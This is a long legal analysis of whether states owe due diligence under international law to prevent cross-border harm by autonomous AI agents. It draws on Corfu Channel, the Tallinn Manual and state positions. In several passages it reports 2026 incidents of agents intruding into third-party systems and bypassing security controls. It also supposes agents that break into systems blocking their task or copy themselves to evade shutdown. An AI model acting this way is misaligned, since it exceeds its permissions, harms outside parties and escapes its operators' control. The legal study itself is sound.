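Testing is worthwhile, since it costs $3 million and avoids an expected loss of $6 million. Confinement costs $20 million and avoids an expected loss of only $2 million if the government considers the hospital accident alone. Adding a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster raises the avoided loss to $27 million, which makes confinement worthwhile, but a one-in-a-million chance raises it to only $2.25 million, which does not. The decision on confinement therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure.

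International courts do not decide cases by weighing total gains against total losses, partly because the people who profit from the AI agent and the people it injures live in different countries. Adding their gains and losses together would allow a rich state to injure a poor one whenever the activity was profitable enough. In *Trail Smelter*, the tribunal's rule against serious injury by fumes made no exception for a smelter that earned more than the farmers lost.

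Some duties, such as the procedural ones in *Pulp Mills*, also apply whatever the result of the calculation. Under *Bosnia v. Serbia*, a state may have to make an effort even if it would probably fail, though a strict calculation might give that effort no value.

Deciding what is "reasonable" involves a judgement about fairness as well as facts. Besson thinks judges increasingly avoid this judgement and instead check whether a state followed set procedures or technical standards, partly because states distrust judges who exercise much discretion. She regards this shift as a loss.

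Cost still matters. Article 10 of the 2001 articles lists the means and costs of prevention, and the importance of the activity, among the factors states should weigh when they consult one another. Besson adds that due diligence cannot impose a disproportionate burden. A government might therefore use a calculation like the one above to explain its decision, but it should not expect the calculation to settle a dispute.

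### Whether the law already requires states to regulate catastrophic AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to regulate AI before the danger is proven. They hold that the probability of AI causing human extinction is unknown but greater than zero. As evidence of concern, they cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, that it covers threats of this kind, and that it creates the duty to regulate when combined with the right to life in human rights law.

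The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a non-binding UN text on the environment. Under Principle 15, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

Courts have since given the precautionary principle more legal weight. In 2011 ITLOS held that precaution is part of a sponsoring state's due diligence, and that a state would breach its duty by disregarding "plausible indications of potential risks" (paragraph 131). The International Court of Justice agreed in its climate opinion (paragraph 294). The argument therefore does not depend on human rights law. A catastrophe that crossed borders would be the gravest kind of transboundary harm, so a state that ignored plausible indications of one would fail to exercise due diligence.

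The legal status of precaution is a weak point. ITLOS found only a trend towards making it customary law (paragraph 135). In 2025 the Court said that precaution, "where applicable", guides states in working out the standard of care. On that view, precaution helps define how much an existing duty requires of a state but does not create a new duty. Both opinions concerned the environment rather than AI. Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still debate the principle's exact contours.

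A nonzero probability of harm is also not enough to trigger a duty, because almost any technology could conceivably lead to disaster. The test of plausible indications requires more. The 2026 incidents, in which agents entered other parties' systems, probably meet it for that kind of intrusion. They are much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction, which would require many further steps. A survey of researchers helps to show that the concern is serious, but it records opinions and is not the kind of evidence that the climate panel's reports gave the Court.

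The right to life is an awkward basis for a duty to people abroad, because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. This matters less for extinction, since a state's own residents would die too. But in 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that the right requires states to take reasonable measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life. Governments that think extinction from AI is far-fetched would say that it is not reasonably foreseeable.

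Even if states accepted the duty, they could disagree about what it requires. Under the principle, uncertainty does not excuse delay, but states could still disagree over whether to license developers, limit the computing power used for training or ban some systems. A government could claim that almost any AI law complies. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems, but Druzin and colleagues say it does not directly confront the risk of extinction. Governments may also argue that regulation has risks of its own, such as delaying medical advances or driving developers to countries with weaker rules.

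Timing may be the hardest problem. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the Court held that the duty to act begins when a state should know of the risk, but that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide actually occurs. If the same rule applied to AI, a court could not find that a state had breached its duty to prevent a catastrophe until the catastrophe had happened.

The argument seems persuasive as a case for investigating the danger but weak as a case for any particular restriction. The climate opinion supports a duty to seek information, and a failure to assess a risk can be a breach before any harm occurs. A claim that a government never examined a plausible danger from its own AI laboratories would therefore be more likely to succeed than a claim that it should have banned a model.

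### Three kinds of host state

No court has applied these factors to AI, so what follows is an estimate of what other states could reasonably ask.

A state that hosts frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, could expect the heaviest demands because it can legally require developers to hand over test results, hire people who understand them, and give orders to the companies' managers. Other states could reasonably ask it for most of the steps adapted from the 2001 articles, from a checked assessment before release to emergency warnings. Its duty would weaken, though not necessarily disappear, once a customer abroad was running a copy of a model that the developer could no longer change or switch off.

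A state that hosts only data centres has physical control but usually little knowledge. Data centre operators may not know what their customers' programs do, and a government that inspected everything would invade the privacy of many innocent people. It would be more reasonable to expect the state to require data centres to verify the identity of large customers and keep basic records, and to have an official who can receive foreign warnings at any hour. After a credible warning the government has actual knowledge, as Iran did in *Tehran Hostages*, and would struggle to defend a week's delay in acting.

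Such a state might object that strict rules are for rich countries with AI industries. ITLOS considered a similar objection about seabed mining and held that developed and developing sponsoring states have the same general responsibilities, because companies could otherwise set up in countries with lighter controls, creating sponsoring states "of convenience" (paragraph 159). The tribunal did allow the precautionary approach to apply more or less strictly depending on a state's actual scientific knowledge and technical capability. The ruling interpreted one treaty, but the same concern applies to data centres, which companies can build wherever the rules are weakest.

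A state with little technical capacity has the best excuse. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state's failure to take preventive measures may not show a lack of due diligence if it cannot obtain or properly act on the relevant science (paragraph 283). Nobody could reasonably expect such a state to evaluate a frontier model. Still, the commentary to the 2001 articles calls for some vigilance from any government. At a minimum, other states could ask it to have a law against breaking into computers, answer requests for help, pass on warnings and seek assistance when it cannot act alone. Lack of capacity would be a much weaker defence if the state refused free technical help while an agent on its territory was damaging systems abroad. It would also be much weaker if the state attracted a large foreign data centre by promising not to regulate it, since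 it could have made the company pay for inspectors.

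## Whether the duty covers harm done through computer networks

AI agents mostly act on other people's systems through networks, and the harm often involves no visible physical damage. Most of the leading judgments on preventing harm concern ships, smoke, rivers and embassies. If the duty to prevent harm covers only physical damage, much of what an AI agent might do abroad falls outside it.

### The limit to physical consequences

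The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) apply only to activities that risk significant harm "through their physical consequences" (Article 1). In paragraph 16 of the commentary to that article, the Commission explained that it set this limit to keep the subject manageable by excluding harm from states' monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. For example, if a country raises its interest rates and a neighbour's economy suffers, the neighbour cannot use the articles to demand an impact assessment. The Commission's explanation does not mention computer networks.

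Paragraph 17 makes the limit stricter by requiring that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the consequences flow from that quality. The Commission gave the example of a stockpile of weapons. The risk that the explosives will go off by accident counts, but the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war does not, because that use does not follow from the nature of the stockpile.

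The articles would therefore cover a data centre whose fuel tanks leak into a border river. They would not cover an AI agent in the same building that copies a foreign company's customer records, however much the company loses, or one that hijacks a website and posts false notices on it. An agent that makes a foreign dam release water is a harder case, because the flood is physical but running a program is not obviously an activity with a physical quality. The flooded state could argue that an agent acting against its operator's wishes is more like explosives going off by accident than a person choosing to fire a weapon. That comparison is fair, but it does not show that software has the physical quality that paragraph 17 requires.

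Harm must also be significant, which the Commission defined as more than "detectable" but not necessarily "serious" or "substantial". It must be a real detriment, measurable by objective standards, to something such as health, industry or property. The Commission accepted that ideas of what is significant change over time. A government could plausibly argue that the theft of a million health records is significant today, but it would still have to show that the harm falls within the limit to physical consequences.

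The articles are not a treaty, so this limit shows only what the Commission chose to write about, and customary law may reach further. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) argue in *Cyber Due Diligence* that the no-harm rule was never confined to physical damage. They note that the *Trail Smelter* tribunal referred to injurious acts in general and drew on cases about weapons and the treatment of foreigners. They also cite Quentin-Baxter, who wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to reduce the Commission's topic to ecological questions. His remark is weaker evidence than the tribunal's reasoning, since a harm can be unrelated to ecology and still be physical.

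Costa Rica takes a similar view in its official position on cyber operations. It considers the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm customary and believes that it extends to non-physical harm, including harm done through computer networks (paragraph 29). Its examples are online incitement to violence and disinformation campaigns that hurt individuals, and it cites a 1936 treaty on broadcasting for support. By contrast, *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law* (Kenny 2023) lists harmful broadcasts among the subjects on which states have accepted only non-binding commitments. The 1936 treaty suggests that Kenny's claim is too sweeping, but the treaty binds only its parties, so it is weak evidence of a customary duty.

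### Rules 6 and 7 of the Tallinn Manual

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), edited by Michael Schmitt, is the best-known attempt to write a rule specifically for networks. A group of international lawyers wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, Estonia. It restates the law as they understand it and does not bind any state.

Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, to be used for certain operations against other states. Rule 7 requires it to take all feasible measures to end them. Four conditions narrow these rules.

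First, the operation must affect a right of the other state. The experts judged a private person's operation by whether it would have been unlawful if the host state had done it, and an AI agent's operation would have to be judged the same way. A government that shut down a foreign hospital's network would probably violate the other country's sovereignty, but Britain, for one, denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that such an intrusion can break. The experts considered most cyber espionage lawful, so an agent could copy a great many foreign records without doing anything that would have been unlawful for a state.

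Second, the consequences must be serious and adverse, which is a higher bar than the Commission's "significant" harm, though they need not include physical damage. Coco and de Souza Dias think the experts borrowed this threshold from the no-harm rule and that the *Corfu Channel* judgment contains no such threshold. The two approaches may often lead to the same result in practice, since Coco and de Souza Dias also accept that a state need not answer for the brief defacement of an unimportant government website, because the defacement may violate no right.

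Third, the host state must have known or should have known of the operation. Fourth, the operation must be under way or imminent. The experts rejected a general duty to prevent future operations, so states do not have to monitor their networks continuously. They thought prevention was technically unrealistic because harmful operations are so numerous and fast, and they worried about privacy.

The fourth condition would exclude many incidents involving AI agents, because an agent may enter a system, copy what it finds and leave before anyone notices, with nothing left to end. The rules work better when an agent keeps attacking after the victim's government has sent a warning.

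Coco and de Souza Dias reject the fourth condition. They argue that a duty to use reasonable efforts already adjusts to what each state can do, so there is no need to exclude prevention altogether. They add a separate obligation to have a minimum of governmental machinery, such as adequate laws against computer crime. Effort alone would not satisfy this obligation, though the minimum depends on a state's resources. On this view, a government with no power to order an operator to stop an agent might be at fault before it received any particular warning.

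No court has applied any of these texts to an AI agent. The table gives the likely results.

| What the agent does abroad | 2001 articles | Tallinn Rules 6 and 7 | No-harm rule without a physical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a company's customer records | Outside | Probably outside, as most spying is lawful | Covered if the harm is significant |
| Defaces a minor government website for an hour | Outside | Outside, as the effect is not serious | Probably outside, as the harm is not significant |
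| Shuts down a hospital's network for days | Doubtful, even if patients are hurt | Covered if the shutdown violates sovereignty and the host state knows, or should know, while it continues | Covered |
| Makes a dam release water | Arguable | Covered on the same conditions | Covered |

### The voluntary norm

Governments have been more cautious than the Tallinn experts. In 2015 a UN group of government-appointed experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts involving information and communications technology. The group deliberately wrote "should" and listed the sentence among voluntary, non-binding norms. The General Assembly endorsed the group's report by consensus.

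In 2021 a later group, from 25 states including all five permanent members of the Security Council, repeated the norm and explained it. Under the norm, a state that knows of such an act on its territory, or that another state notifies in good faith, is expected to take reasonable and feasible steps to detect, investigate and address the situation. The explanation refers to private groups as well as states, which is important for AI agents because, strictly, only a state can commit an internationally wrongful act. A parallel working group, open to all UN members, could not agree in 2021 on any wording about due diligence. Its chair moved the passage from the first draft into a separate summary of disputed points.

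If a state breaks a binding rule, it must stop and make reparation, and the injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. Ignoring a voluntary norm has none of these consequences. The injured state can protest, or take unfriendly but lawful steps such as expelling diplomats.

The norm is still useful. If an AI agent attacks a country's hospitals, that country's foreign ministry can cite a text that the host government has endorsed and describe the response it expects under that text. But the norm does not make it a breach of international law for the host government to refuse.

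The word "voluntary" also does not cancel any separate binding duty. The 2021 group wrote that norms and existing international law "sit alongside each other". The group's use of "voluntary" is good evidence that many governments doubted there was a binding duty, but it does not prove that there was none.

### What governments have said

Many governments call the duty binding. Finland said in 2020 that states clearly have an obligation not to knowingly let anyone use their territory to do serious harm to other states, through computers or by other means. France has also referred to an obligation, which it applies to the acts of private groups. *Due diligence*, part of a collection of national positions run partly by the CCDCOE research centre in Tallinn, records that the Netherlands considers due diligence an obligation in its own right, one whose violation may be internationally wrongful.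 Germany derives the obligation from territorial sovereignty in its 2021 position, which is in the same collection. The African Union, which has 55 member states, describes due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation of conduct, limited by each state's capacity and means.

Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Argentina reject the duty or doubt it. Israel objects that rules from one setting may not fit another. It also argues that governments' computer emergency teams already help one another voluntarily, and that this does not show states believe they have a legal duty to do so. New Zealand is "not yet convinced" that a duty specific to cyber operations has formed. If one has, New Zealand would limit it to cases where the state actually knows of the malicious activity, dropping the "should have known" test. Britain argues that states describe the norm as non-binding, which shows there is not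 yet enough practice for a customary rule. Argentina has said that there is no such obligation in cybersecurity.

Some states' statements are difficult to classify as support for a binding duty. Canada wrote in 2022 that no state "should" knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights, and that a state with knowledge "is expected" to act. Australia, whose Medicare portal an AI agent entered in 2026, also says "should". Coco and de Souza Dias nevertheless count Australia as a supporter, because it has said elsewhere that sovereignty brings responsibilities to ensure that activities on a state's territory do not harm others. If Australia wanted to claim that another government had broken a binding duty, its cautious wording would not help.

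### The position of the United States

The United States' view is especially important because most frontier developers are there. In 2011 the Obama administration listed "cybersecurity due diligence" among emerging norms. The United States then joined the consensus on the voluntary norm. In a 2021 statement on how international law applies in cyberspace, it noted that a few states had claimed that states have a general obligation to address harmful activity coming from their territory. It said it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* that would support such a claim.

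Kenny still gave this as the US position in late 2023. It is the clearest official American statement on the point, but it is now five years old and the administration that made it has left office. Another government preparing a claim in 2026 would need to ask Washington whether the position still holds, and would be unwise to assume that the United States has since accepted a binding duty.

The statement is also narrow. It expresses doubt about the evidence for a general obligation, but it does not reject the *Corfu Channel* judgment or rule out duties under particular treaties.

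A state that objects clearly and persistently while a customary rule is forming can escape the rule, and the United States might try to rely on this exception. However, saying that one has not found enough evidence of the rule is a rather weak objection. The exception would not help if the duty is an old general rule applied to new technology, because a state cannot opt out of a rule that already binds it.

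### The dispute over whether the duty binds

The strongest argument for a duty starts from the presumption that general rules apply to new technologies. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that the UN Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. Coco and de Souza Dias argue that general rules also apply to the use of computers. States have repeatedly agreed that international law applies to that use, and there is no evidence that they made an exception for the *Corfu Channel* principle or the no-harm rule, so a state that claims one should have to prove it.

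On this view, the failure to agree on a special cyber rule matters little, because states remain bound by a "patchwork" of existing duties, including those under human rights law and the law of armed conflict. An injured state would not need to show that governments had developed a separate customary rule for cyber operations, let alone one for AI agents.

Kenny thinks this assumes what it needs to prove. He argues that due diligence always depends on another rule, which in *Corfu Channel* was the right of ships to pass through territorial waters. No court has found a comparable rule for private activity on computer networks. He points to the Court's warning in *Bosnia v. Serbia* against a general doctrine for all duties to prevent. He also notes that some dangerous activities have produced no binding duty. For example, states have only non-binding commitments to prevent a banking collapse,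 even though one could start a global financial crisis.

Kenny's evidence about state practice is harder to answer. The Court has required that the practice behind a customary rule be extensive and virtually uniform, and include the states most affected. Kenny knows of no case in which a state acted against a cyber operation on its territory because it thought the law required it to. Several states, including the United States, Britain and Australia, openly conduct operations on foreign networks. So do France and the Netherlands, which support the duty. He also warns that a broad duty to prevent online harm could give governments an excuse for censorship and mass surveillance.

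The offensive operations are weaker evidence than Kenny suggests. A government that breaks into foreign networks may be violating another state's sovereignty, but that is little evidence of whether it must stop private persons from doing the same. Police forces regularly take down criminal servers, but their governments seldom explain whether they are acting from duty or convenience. This silence makes *opinio juris* hard to prove, but it is not evidence that governments believe they are free to do nothing.

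The argument for a duty seems strongest when a state knows that someone on its territory is seriously violating another state's rights and can stop it with reasonable effort. The *Corfu Channel* principle then gives the victim state a good claim, and there is little reason to treat harm done by computer differently. The case is much weaker for a duty to license or monitor AI agents in advance merely because they might do non-physical harm abroad, since too many governments have refused to accept so broad a duty.

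### What has changed since 2025

More governments have now put their views on international law in cyberspace in writing. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reports a survey finding that 17 of NATO's 32 members had issued individual positions by early 2026. EU members also adopted a joint declaration on the subject in November 2024.

A handbook published in 2025 encourages other governments to issue their own positions. According to HaystackID's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook Guiding Nation States*, the handbook warns that others may take a state's silence as acceptance, and notes that states still disagree about whether due diligence is binding. Talita Dias, one of its three authors, also co-wrote the "patchwork" argument, so even a leading supporter of the duty acknowledges this disagreement.

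In July 2025 a second UN working group open to all member states finished its work by consensus and agreed on a permanent forum to continue its discussions, but the 2015 norm remained voluntary. In October 2025 more than sixty states signed a new UN convention against cybercrime in Hanoi. It requires its parties to make unauthorised access to computers a crime and to help one another investigate. These duties are binding and do not depend on physical damage, but they will take effect only after forty states have ratified the convention, and the United States did not sign at the ceremony. The criminal provisions concern people who break into systems intentionally, so they fit an agent's unintended act badly.

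Customary law needs examples of governments acting as they say the law requires, not just positions and treaties. Such examples remain scarce, but governments could supply some in responding to the 2026 incidents. If a victim's government demanded action as a matter of law and the host government accepted that it had to act, that would be better evidence of a binding duty than another position paper. Help that the host government described as voluntary would instead support those who doubt that the duty is binding.

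## Whether due diligence needs a human wrongdoer

A state that invokes due diligence alleges that another state was careless, so in principle it should not have to prove that anyone else did wrong. Several of the leading cases nevertheless involved a human wrongdoer, such as the militants in Tehran. An AI agent's unintended act may involve none. The nearest precedent is *Corfu Channel*, which held Albania responsible for explosions although nobody identified the people who caused them.

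### The minefield off Saranda

On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north from Corfu through a strait close to the Albanian coast. The British navy had swept the channel in 1944, checked it again in early 1945 and found no mines. Off the Bay of Saranda, the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. The International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, a summary of the judgment, gives 45 dead and 42 wounded, though Britain counted 44 dead in its submissions. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel. The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) concluded that the ships had hit mines from this field and that someone had laid it recently.

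Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines itself, but offered no evidence, and Albania's navy consisted of a few launches and motor boats. Britain's main case was that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers at Sibenik, and the Court sent naval experts there to check. It found the evidence too weak for such a serious charge and concluded that those who laid the mines "remain unknown".

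Britain also argued that, whoever laid the mines, they could not have done it without Albania's knowledge. The Court accepted this. It did not presume knowledge merely because the mines were in Albanian waters, but inferred it from the facts beyond reasonable doubt.

Some of these facts concerned Albania's behaviour. Its coastal guns had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946, and its look-outs had orders to report every movement in the channel. When it learned of the minefield, it protested to the UN about the British ships but not about the mines, although laying them without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. It also set up no inquiry into the explosions, though Greece did so at once.

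Other facts concerned what its look-outs could see or hear. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers would have needed at least two hours within view of two look-out posts. The Court's experts sent a blacked-out motor ship past one of the posts on a moonless night, and observers there clearly saw and heard it.

The Court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5. The journal note *Corfu Channel Case* records that the Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented from the finding that Albania knew of the minelaying. He thought probabilities were not enough to condemn a state.

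Because Albania knew of the mines, it had to notify shipping in general and warn the approaching warships. The Court accepted that the mines might have been laid only the night before, which would have left too little time for a general notice. But a look-out reported the warships almost two hours before the first mine exploded, and Albania did nothing to warn them. It therefore owed Britain compensation, which Britain put at £875,000.

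### What the judgment proves

The judgment shows that a state can be responsible for harm even when no one knows who caused it. The Court said that a state on whose territory an unlawful act has occurred may have to give an explanation, and cannot avoid this by replying that it does not know the circumstances or who committed the act. Up to a point, it may also have to say how it used the means it had to investigate. If an AI agent attacked a foreign hospital from a local data centre, the host government could therefore expect questions about what it had done to find out who ran the agent.

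The judgment does not prove that a state can be responsible for harm with no human author. Someone had laid two methodical rows of mines off Saranda, and the only suspects were governments, so the Court had no reason to consider harm that nobody intended. One of the principles it relied on is a state's duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights, which suggests that someone is using the territory.

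However, the Court also relied on elementary considerations of humanity and the freedom of maritime communication, and neither principle refers to an act or a wrongdoer. If the mines had been left over from the war and Albania had known about them, its duty to warn would probably have been the same. A government that knows an AI agent is about to disable a foreign hospital's equipment could have a similar duty, regardless of who or what started the agent. The argument from humanity is much weaker when an agent endangers only a company's sales records.

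### The argument in four steps

A state injured by an AI agent could argue as follows:

1. The duty of due diligence attaches to the source of the harm, not to its author.
2. A state can foresee that AI agents under its jurisdiction or control may harm other states.
3. The state has measures available that would reduce the danger.
4. The state must therefore take those measures, even if nobody ever finds a human being who did wrong.

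*Who Let the Bots Out* (Rohit Gupta, Verfassungsblog, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons. The rules on attribution might not cover a fully autonomous system that exceeded its mandate, so Gupta relies instead on the state's duty to prevent such a system from causing harm, drawing partly on the *Corfu Channel* principle.

The argument combines two lines of authority. In *Corfu Channel*, it was not established who laid the mines, but the Court found that Albania knew of the minefield. In *Pulp Mills* and the other prevention cases, a foreseeable risk was enough, but the operator was known. No court has yet held a state responsible for failing to prevent a merely foreseeable harm by an unknown author, so an opponent could fairly call this a new step. The step seems modest, since *Corfu Channel* does not treat the minelayer's identity as important and the prevention cases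 do not treat actual knowledge as important, but the argument is weaker than the citations might suggest.

### Source and author

A critic could use the wording of *Corfu Channel* to reject the first step. An "act" needs someone to do it, and perhaps only a state can act "contrary to the rights of other States". Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, writes that a cyber operation not attributable to a state, such as one by patriotic hackers or cyber criminals, will generally not violate international law. An AI agent seems even less capable of breaking international law than a criminal.

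This reading does not fit the judgment. The Court held Albania responsible without knowing who had laid the mines, and so without knowing whether they were capable of breaking international law. The phrase makes better sense if it refers to the effect on the victim's rights. The Tallinn experts' test for private hackers does not depend on the hacker's legal status either, so it works for an AI agent too.

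States have also accepted duties concerning harm that no human caused. The 1997 UN convention on international watercourses requires its parties to take appropriate measures against harmful conditions such as floods and ice, "whether resulting from natural causes or human conduct". Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state must publicise any known danger to navigation in its territorial sea, whatever the cause. A sceptic could answer that these treaties cover natural dangers because states expressly agreed to this, and that no treaty does the same for AI agents.

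But an AI agent is much more like a machine than a flood, because people build it and somebody starts it. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Loris Degioanni, the technology chief of the security company Sysdig, says an agent's autonomy always begins with something a human gives it, such as a task, credentials or tools. He was explaining how agents work, not making a legal argument, but it follows that there will nearly always be a human act somewhere in the chain, even if one agent has started another.

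Due diligence can apply even when there is no human wrongdoer, as when the person who started the agent had a lawful purpose and took reasonable care. In *Trail Smelter*, nobody had to show that the company meant to damage farms. On balance this reading seems sound, although a court that wanted to reject it could find some support in the word "acts". Resolution 1540 poses a harder problem because it names the kinds of actor it covers.

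### Sovereignty and intent

If the test is whether the act would have been unlawful for the host state, it matters whether the rule requires intent. Schmitt compares two rules that differ on this point.

A state may violate another's sovereignty without meaning to. Schmitt imagines a state using an autonomous program that maps a foreign computer system and unexpectedly damages it. The state meant only to spy, which is generally lawful, but Schmitt concludes that unintended damage of a sufficient kind is a violation because the rule on sovereignty does not require intent. By the same reasoning, a state would violate sovereignty if its AI agent shut down a foreign hospital's network by mistake.

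Intervention is different because it means coercing another state in matters that international law leaves it free to decide, and Schmitt thinks coercion implies a purpose. In another of his examples, a state steals another state's vaccine research during a pandemic, and the laboratories have to close while they check their data. The theft slows the victim state's response, but on his reasoning it is not an intervention unless the thief meant to deprive the government of a choice. An agent's unintended act would therefore almost never count as an intervention.

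*Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026), by Tsvetelina van Benthem in EJIL: Talk!, takes up the same issue after the 2026 incidents. She asks what would happen if a state's defensive AI system, unknown to the people who deployed it, mounted an operation that interfered with another state's sovereignty. She notes that a violation may consist of infringing territorial integrity or interfering with inherently governmental functions. The second kind could matter a great deal for AI agents, since one that blocked tax payments or altered an electoral roll might interfere with government without damaging any equipment.

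The hardest objection comes from states, such as Britain, that do not accept sovereignty as a separate rule. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, explains the dispute as a trade-off in which a rule of sovereignty protects a state from foreign intrusions but limits its own operations abroad. On the British view, an agent's unintended intrusion would seldom violate any right of the victim state, because intervention requires intent and few intrusions are serious enough to be a use of force. The *Corfu Channel* principle would therefore seldom apply, and the victim would have to rely on the no-harm rule, whose application to computer networks is disputed.

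Under *Corfu Channel*, a host state's responsibility depends on its knowledge, not on anyone's intent. This test suits AI agents well. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert warns that a hostile action may no longer reflect any human decision, and that leaders may read an accident as an attack. A government that relies on due diligence can ask the host state to stop the agent without first accusing anyone of hostility.

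### Foreseeing the kind of harm

States could object to the second step by arguing that nobody can predict what an agent will do. If that were a complete answer, a government would be less responsible the less its developers understood their products. Courts in many countries have avoided a similar result in negligence cases by asking whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. In a Scottish case that reached the House of Lords in 1963, Post Office workers left paraffin lamps by an open manhole, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion. The boy won because burns were a foreseeable danger of such lamps, even though nobody could have expected the explosion.

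Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, takes a similar approach to states' own cyber operations. He argues that international law is moving towards objective standards, and that a state that deploys an AI system knowingly accepts a risk of unintended interactions. His example is Stuxnet, malicious software reportedly designed for particular industrial control systems but which spread beyond them. He treats such spread as foreseeable even if nobody wanted it.

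Marques's argument is about states that deploy AI. A host state has usually not deployed the agent in question and may not even know that it exists. A deploying state chooses to take the risk, but a host state has at most permitted it, so foreseeability should count less against the host. Foreseeability may still require the host to make general rules.

Foreseeability is difficult to judge because it depends on how generally the harm is described. It is foreseeable that an AI agent may do something harmful, but the same is true of cars, chemicals and people, and the details of a particular intrusion are never foreseeable. A workable test would be whether the description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. "An agent with internet access may break into a system that blocks its task" passes, because a government can require developers to restrict the agent's access, monitor what it does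 and report intrusions. A government should not be responsible for a kind of harm that no competent observer had described.

The 2026 incidents have made intrusion much easier to foresee. EJIL: Talk! lists several, including OpenAI agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, their takeover of a German website, and a fourth incident that Anthropic reported involving an early version of its Claude model. According to Live Science, OpenAI has said that agents have affected dozens of third parties by bypassing security controls or causing other problems. In the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, lawyers say that the more often such incidents occur, the easier it becomes to argue in American civil claims that the next one was foreseeable.

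A government that hosted a frontier laboratory in 2023 could have plausibly argued that this kind of harm was speculative, but in October 2026 that argument would be very weak. Foreseeability does not determine what the government had to do. Verfassungsblog concedes that states may plead that they made their best efforts or that the system was a "black box", and expects such pleas to succeed often. Gupta adds that a state would at least have to show it had some domestic regulation.

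He also mentions *force majeure*, the defence that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made it materially impossible to perform an obligation. It should rarely matter here, since a state that took reasonable care needs no defence. Under the Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state cannot use the defence if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had assumed the risk.

### Measures that need no culprit

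If the third step depended on prosecuting, licensing or giving orders to someone, an agent with no identifiable operator would defeat it.

But Albania only had to send a warning, not find the minelayers or clear the mines. A host government can likewise disconnect a server, freeze the account that pays for it, preserve its records and alert other countries without knowing who started the agent. For each of these measures, it only needs to know where the agent is running.

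Governments can also act in advance, through rules that do not depend on intent. Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that fail to take reasonable precautions and whose models then cause harm (Edison, 2026, *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*). Strict liability in domestic law would go further. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* quotes a comparison with the owner of a tiger, who is liable if it escapes and bites someone, however careful the owner was. International law does not require either measure, but because both are available, it is harder for a government to claim that it could do nothing about harm that involved no guilty mind.

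The duty therefore still applies when an agent has no identifiable operator, but it covers less. It mostly requires the state to make rules before the harm occurs and to respond quickly once someone reports it. Even if the state fully meets that duty, the victim could lose everything on its servers.

### Which state is the source

In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice could easily tell that the mines off Saranda were in Albanian waters, because the mines did not move. It left open where they had come from. By analogy, a state whose territory holds the servers running an AI agent is in Albania's position, even if the agent came from elsewhere.

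But an agent usually consists of a model that chooses the next action and other software that carries it out, and the two often run in different places, possibly in different countries. If the software calls the model over the internet, the developer's servers take part in every step, and the developer can stop the agent by cutting off access. If the agent has its own copy of the model, the developer cannot stop it this way. The developer's government may therefore be able to stop one agent through the developer but not another that looks identical to the victim.

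It seems most sensible to treat every state that can make someone stop or restrain the agent as a state of origin. None should be able to excuse its own inaction by pointing to another's.

Speed is a greater problem. An agent might rent a server, copy itself there and delete the original within minutes. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court made the duty depend on the time available. Albania might not have been able to notify all shipping overnight, but it could have warned four ships in two hours. A state that hosted an agent for ten minutes could hardly have breached its duty in that time. But if it later finds records showing where the agent went, it has information that the next host lacks. The reasoning in *Corfu Channel* supports a duty to pass this information on if the danger is serious, though the Court was dealing with a danger still inside Albania's waters.

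### Four constructed cases

All four cases are hypothetical. In each, A is the developer's country, B has the servers and C is the victim's country.

A company in State A rents servers in State B for an AI agent that collects prices. The agent breaks into a water company's systems in State C and interrupts the supply for three days. No one intended this. The lack of a human wrongdoer does not give A a defence, because intrusion by such agents is now foreseeable and A can regulate the company. C would have a good claim against A if A had made no rules for these agents. The claim would probably fail if A had required sensible testing and monitoring and had checked that the company complied.

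C's claim against B depends mainly on when B learned of the attack. If C sent B the server's address on the first morning and B did nothing until the supply came back, B had nearly three days to act on a precise warning, whereas Albania had less than two hours. If C sent no warning, B would probably have no case to answer, because hosting thousands of foreign customers does not by itself show that B knew what one of them was running.

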